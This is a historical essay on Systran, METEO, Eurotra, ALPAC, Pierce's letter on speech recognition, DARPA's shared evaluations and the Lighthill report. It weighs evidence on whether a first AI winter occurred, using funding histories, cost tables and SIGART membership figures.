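*Systran Development at the EC Commission 1976 to 1992* (Pigott, 1993) describes how Systran works. Toma followed no linguistic theory and fitted the processing of language to what computers could do. The dictionaries hold single words with their grammar and meaning, as well as whole phrases and words in particular contexts. The program makes six passes through a sentence to work out its parts of speech, clauses and grammatical relations. It then chooses translations and produces the endings and word order of the other language. In 1976 Systran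 translated "on the other hand" into French as *sur l'autre main*, which refers to a literal hand. The developers fixed such errors by adding the phrases to the dictionary, and eventually did this for hundreds of thousands of idioms.

Toma continued his work with money from the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft, West Germany's research funding body, and had a prototype running by 1967. Systran replaced the older system at FTD in 1970, though Pigott puts its installation in 1969.

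A working group of the U.S. Air Force (1976) later examined the results. Of 41,098 pages of Russian that FTD had translated, 51 percent were unedited machine output and 34 percent were partly edited. Only 2 percent were fully edited machine translations, and people had translated the other 12 percent. The direct costs per 1,000 words were:

| Type of translation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Machine, unedited | $8.63 |
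| Machine, partly edited | $17.87 |
| Human, draft | $27.28 |
| Machine, finished | $32.38 |
| Human, finished | $36.00 |

FTD had saved money mainly by editing less. A fully edited machine translation still cost more than a human draft, so ALPAC's doubts about the economics of postediting held up fairly well. But ALPAC had also doubted that analysts would accept raw output, and by 1975 the Air Force's scientific advisers found the system's output "highly acceptable" to FTD's analysts.

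Although the working group had an Air Force chairman and was partly assessing the Air Force's own system, it did not oversell the results. It concluded that machine translation could not handle journalism or literary prose without excessive editing, and the other agencies it surveyed still relied on human translators. For the near term it recommended machine aids, which it expected to raise productivity by 60 percent, close to the result of the Mannheim test.

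The European Commission signed its first Systran contract at the end of 1975. It assigned six translators to the project in February 1976, but after two months all but Pigott went back to ordinary translation because they saw little future in it. Outside evaluators were fairly positive later that year, but Systran took more than another decade to come into general use within the Commission. By May 1993 it was translating almost 1,500 texts a month, averaging six pages each.

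### METEO and Eurotra

Canada had success with METEO, a much narrower system that researchers at the University of Montreal developed. It began translating weather reports in 1976. Weather reports suit machine translation because forecasters use a small vocabulary and repeat the same short sentence patterns. A word like "front" has only one likely meaning in a forecast, so the program rarely had to make the kind of choice between meanings that Bar-Hillel thought impossible for a machine. The 1954 demonstration had also relied on a small vocabulary, but METEO translated sentences that people needed.

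Eurotra was far more ambitious. The European Community began the project in 1982 to translate its official and business documents, and its nine official languages made 72 directions of translation possible (author's calculation). Ishizaki (1989), in *Machine Translation Projects*, reports that the plan called for a prototype with 2,500 words in the second half of 1988 and 20,000 words two years later. Pigott contrasts Eurotra's advanced design with Systran's slow, practical development. Yet in 1993 the Commission was relying on Systran and expected its use there to double within six months.

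### Later judgements and the return of US money

King (1984), in *When Is the Next ALPAC Report Due*, wrote that ALPAC had "effectively killed" machine translation research in the United States, while some European projects survived. "Killed" is too strong even on King's own evidence, because one sign of revival she cited was a German company's plan to market the system developed at Texas. She also thought the early American methods had been inadequate, and that researchers had recognised this too late to save their funding.

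In *A Japanese View of Machine Translation* (1989), JEIDA, a Japanese electronics industry association, compared ALPAC's conclusions with the technology of the time and the Japanese translation market. In the subtitle, it called for "translation harmonization of humans and computers". Japan's circumstances were different, since ALPAC had found more than enough translators for American needs, whereas Hutchins describes international trade creating more work than translation services in Japan, Canada and Europe could handle.

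In December 1989 the National Academy of Sciences, which had published ALPAC's report, hosted a meeting on Japanese-English machine translation. The National Research Council's *Report of a Symposium on Japanese to English Machine Translation* (1990) records the meeting. According to Pedtke, the Defense Department's research agency DARPA and the National Security Agency sponsored most of the government's machine translation research from the mid-1980s. In 1993 a White House committee recommended that the government promote machine translation as a critical technology.

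By 1997, more than 100,000 people could use Systran through an intelligence network, and they ran several thousand translations a month. Pedtke still called the investment "insufficient and sporadic" and expected his unit to lose nearly all its development money in 1998.

### Machine translation now

Useful machine translation in ALPAC's sense now exists. Free online services had made it a mass-market product by the late 1990s, and today's best language models rarely mistake the sense of a word, although some models tested in 2025 invented content. Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed 19 professional translators in early 2026. Most were willing to use AI tools but wanted a trained translator to check the results. The interviews did not measure quality, and the researchers recruited participants partly through personal contacts. They also cite a British survey of 787 members of a translators'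 trade organisation, in which 36 percent reported job losses from AI.

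## Did ALPAC begin an AI winter?

An AI winter is a period when funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and confidence in it fall sharply. Many histories of AI list ALPAC among the causes of the first one. ALPAC did hurt machine translation in the United States, but there is little evidence that it hurt the rest of AI. The same history includes two later critiques: a 1969 letter on speech recognition by Pierce, ALPAC's chairman, and a 1973 British report on AI by James Lighthill.

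### Pierce's letter

Pierce published "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Liberman (2010) quotes its main passages in *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the engineer who led IBM's speech research, and calls Pierce's piece much more direct than ALPAC's report because no committee wrote it.

Pierce began by arguing that speech recognition attracted money for the same reason as schemes to turn water into petrol or extract gold from the sea. Nobody, he said, raises "thoughtlessly given dollars" by offering to make soap 10 percent cheaper. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour", he wrote, and he thought the glamour blinded the researchers as much as their sponsors. His list also included going to the moon, which seems odd because the first landing took place that year. Replying to a reader of *Obituary for Fred Jelinek at Computational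 Linguistics* (2010), Liberman suggests that Pierce meant commercial trips to the moon.

Pierce's scientific argument was that people hear much less of what others say than they think, and guess the rest. In *Whither Speech Recognition*, Furui (2015) summarizes the letter and gives Pierce's example of a noisy train, where a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a general "phonetic typewriter", a machine that types whatever anyone says, was impossible unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. This is very close to Bar-Hillel's argument about the box in the pen, but Pierce was more careful because he stated what a program would need, whereas Bar-Hillel had ruled out any imaginable program.

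He also attacked the researchers' methods, writing that most of them behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". In his account, a typical researcher relied on inspiration or untested rules to build an elaborate system, which then did very little or failed for obscure reasons. Nobody gained any clear knowledge from it: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." This is the strongest part of the letter, because if each group builds a different system and tries it on different words and speakers, nobody can tell which idea helped.

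A presentation published by IEEE (2021) reproduces Pierce's request that people ask themselves why they were in the field and what they could expect to achieve. He did not ask for a new research programme.

ALPAC had similarly reasoned that sponsors were paying for a practical result that nobody yet knew how to produce. But ALPAC had tested machine translation and proposed other research to fund. In the letter, Pierce reported no new tests and gave no evidence for his charge of deceit.

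### Speech research after the letter

According to Furui, the letter led Bell Laboratories to stop its research on speech recognition. Fumitada Itakura, on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT, restarted it a few years later. Pierce was a senior research executive at Bell, so he may well have been able to stop the work without publishing anything.

The effect elsewhere is less clear. Liberman says that Pierce's two interventions halted most American research on machine translation and speech recognition, and that the letter did even more damage than ALPAC. He writes that in the decade or so after 1972, most American companies and academics either avoided speech recognition or kept to very limited problems, such as recognising isolated words from a small vocabulary spoken by one known person. Roe and Wilpon judge in *Whither Speech Recognition: The Next 25 Years* (1993) that Pierce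 succeeded in "curtailing, but not stopping" the research.

Their version fits the record better. IBM started a group on continuous speech in early 1972, as Jelinek (2009) recalls. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) also funded research on speech "understanding", in which programs were to use knowledge of language and of the task to work out what a speaker had said. Pierce had said a machine would need roughly this kind of knowledge. ARPA's *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975) list presentations on work at Carnegie Mellon University, Haskins Laboratories and elsewhere, and one on possible military uses. By then the groups had systems they could demonstrate, but money was very tight.

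*How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a column by the historian Thomas Haigh in *Communications of the ACM*, calls the speech systems that Raj Reddy built at Carnegie Mellon "startlingly capable". They divided the job among separate processes that exchanged information through a shared "blackboard". Bill Benzon studied under ALPAC's David Hays in the mid-1970s and wrote abstracts of ARPA's speech reports. In a comment on Liberman's obituary, he wrote that great strides came within a decade, but by methods unlike those he had been reading about.

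### Shared tests and the return of funding

Those methods came largely from Jelinek's group at IBM. The group estimated how likely a sequence of words was from counts of how often words follow one another in real text. Such a model understands nothing, and Jelinek's favourite adjective for it was "moronic". Yet it did some of what Pierce had thought would require a native speaker's knowledge.

The group also changed how researchers judged systems. It trained competing algorithms on the same material, tested them on the same recordings and scored them automatically with a measure chosen in advance. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a new speech programme at DARPA, extended this approach to whole research groups by having every group in the programme use the same training material and take the same test.

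Liberman thinks DARPA did this at first mainly to persuade sceptics that the new programme would avoid "glamour and deceit". Many researchers complained that the frequent tests made them feel they were back in kindergarten. But the programme supplied the task and the data, so newcomers could enter the field easily. The scores also let DARPA show gradual progress, which justified steady funding for decades before any product was very successful. DARPA later extended the approach to machine translation.

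The shared tests directly addressed Pierce's complaint about method by turning the work into experiments. They also provided practical ways to evaluate translations, which ALPAC had put first on its list of subjects for support. Carroll's experiment had depended on human raters, so nobody could have repeated it after every change to a program, but an automatic score made it possible to test each change.

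Liberman is not a neutral judge of this history, since he and Kenneth Church count themselves in the generation that brought statistics back into the field (*The Future of Computational Linguistics*, Church and Liberman, 2021). They also credit the growing supply of data and better computers, not just the tests. They warn that test material usually comes from the same source as training material, which makes a system look better than its users will find it. Progress was slow even with the tests. In surveys in both 1997 and 2003, speech experts expected various results to take another decade.

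Opinions of Pierce are mixed. Liberman accepts his complaint about method but thinks he had the order of events wrong. Pierce expected science to come before engineering, but decades of small engineering improvements produced working systems, and linguists can now use the same algorithms to study language. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) lists Pierce's scepticism about speech recognition and machine translation among the reasons researchers lost interest in learning from data. Pierce deserves only part of the blame, since Church's list also includes Noam Chomsky's attack on statistical models of grammar, which appeared nine years before ALPAC's report, and ALPAC had named statistics among the subjects it wanted the government to support.

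### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council commissioned a report on AI from Sir James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician, and it appeared in 1973. In an earlier column, *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (2023), Haigh writes that the council wanted the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, Britain's most important centre for AI. If so, the council had largely decided the outcome before Lighthill began.

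Lighthill divided the field into three kinds of work:

- practical automation for industry
- computer studies of how the brain works
- attempts to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence

He supported the automation and the brain research but opposed funding the attempt to unite them. That was a severe verdict, because many AI researchers saw this attempt as central to their field.

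Haigh draws on the historian Jon Agar's reinterpretation of the report. AI researchers had blurred the categories, which let them present a narrow success as a step towards general intelligence. The same blurring left them exposed to critics, who could accept the narrow success but deny that it was such a step, since a program that solves one kind of puzzle may reveal nothing about intelligence in general.

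ALPAC had similarly backed translators' aids and linguistics but not a practical translation machine. In both cases, the critics supported work that looked useful or scientific and rejected the goal that had attracted much of the money.

The two reports differ in most other ways:

| | ALPAC, 1966 | Lighthill, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned it | National Academy of Sciences, at the request of three US agencies | Science Research Council, UK |
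| Author | A committee that included two former machine translation researchers | One applied mathematician |
| Scope | Translation and computational linguistics | AI as a whole |
| Experiments | Tests of quality, reading and postediting | None of its own |
| Recommendation | Fund linguistics and aids for translators | Fund automation and brain research, not general machine intelligence |
| Effect | US money for machine translation shrank | British support for AI fell, with a disputed effect abroad |

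ALPAC's tests had serious faults, but they produced figures that critics could check and recalculate. Lighthill's case depended much more on his own judgement of what the field had achieved. A committee should also be less open to one person's prejudices, though ALPAC may have been less united than its report suggests. Hirst (2013) notes that Hays later claimed to have been a dissenter on the committee.

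British support did recover in the 1980s, when Japan's plans for a new generation of computers alarmed Western governments and Britain launched its own programme, the Alvey project.

### Was there a first AI winter?

*A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual account. In the 1960s, researchers' exaggerated promises and excited press coverage raised expectations too high. ALPAC and Lighthill then published grim assessments, the American and British governments cut their support for AI at universities, and DARPA began to demand timetables and specific results. On this account, the winter lasted until the 1980s.

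Toosi and colleagues add that the ALPAC and Lighthill reports were mostly about artificial neural networks, which is wrong. ALPAC assessed translation, and Lighthill mainly criticized the attempt to build a general science of machine intelligence. Their account also combines three different claims: that machine translation declined, that a few leading AI laboratories lost funding, and that AI as a whole shrank.

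The decline of American machine translation is well established. Even Haigh, who rejects the idea of a first AI winter, accepts that US funding for translation "dried up" after ALPAC. That is slightly overstated, because the Air Force kept funding its own system.

There is also reasonable evidence that some leading laboratories lost money, but little of it suggests that ALPAC was the cause. Lighthill targeted Michie's laboratory. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) lost its ARPA money for a robot project, and ARPA's speech programme was short of funds by 1975. But ARPA had supported AI generously in the 1960s, and by the 1970s, after ALPAC had reported, it was giving Carnegie Mellon substantial sums. If ALPAC had turned ARPA against AI in general, Carnegie Mellon should have found that money much harder to get.

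Haigh points to a more likely cause in the United States, a law that barred ARPA from funding work without a direct military purpose. Congress passed it during the Vietnam War because it was worried about military influence on universities. Haigh dates the law to 1973, the year of Lighthill's report, so their effects are easy to confuse. The law would have hurt a laboratory with a large ARPA grant even without Lighthill's report. Haigh considers it unclear whether an attack on one controversial British laboratory had any broad effect on funding abroad.

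The claim that AI as a whole declined is the weakest of the three. Haigh cites the membership of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American computing society. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what were supposedly the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 percent between 1969 and 1978. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in a large collection of English texts during the 1970s. Growth in the phrase's use had stalled in the mid-1960s, which most writers describe as a golden age for AI.

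Membership measures interest in AI, which can grow while grants are falling. Haigh gives no totals for AI funding in these years and presents his figures as a first step. SIGART's growth also owes something to the rapid expansion of computing. Its membership grew by about 23 percent a year between 1973 and 1978, while the number of American computer science degrees awarded grew by an average of about 20 percent a year over the decade to 1981 (author's calculation). AI therefore roughly kept pace with a fast-growing subject, which is less impressive than Haigh's comparison with the ACM but still hard to describe as a winter.

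The decline of AI in the late 1980s was broad. The phrase "AI winter" was in use by 1984, when Drew McDermott of Yale warned a conference that excessive expectations might end in disaster. His worst case was that companies would lose interest, money would disappear and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Within a few years much of this had happened. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, and the market collapsed for expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in Haigh's collection of texts as at its peak.
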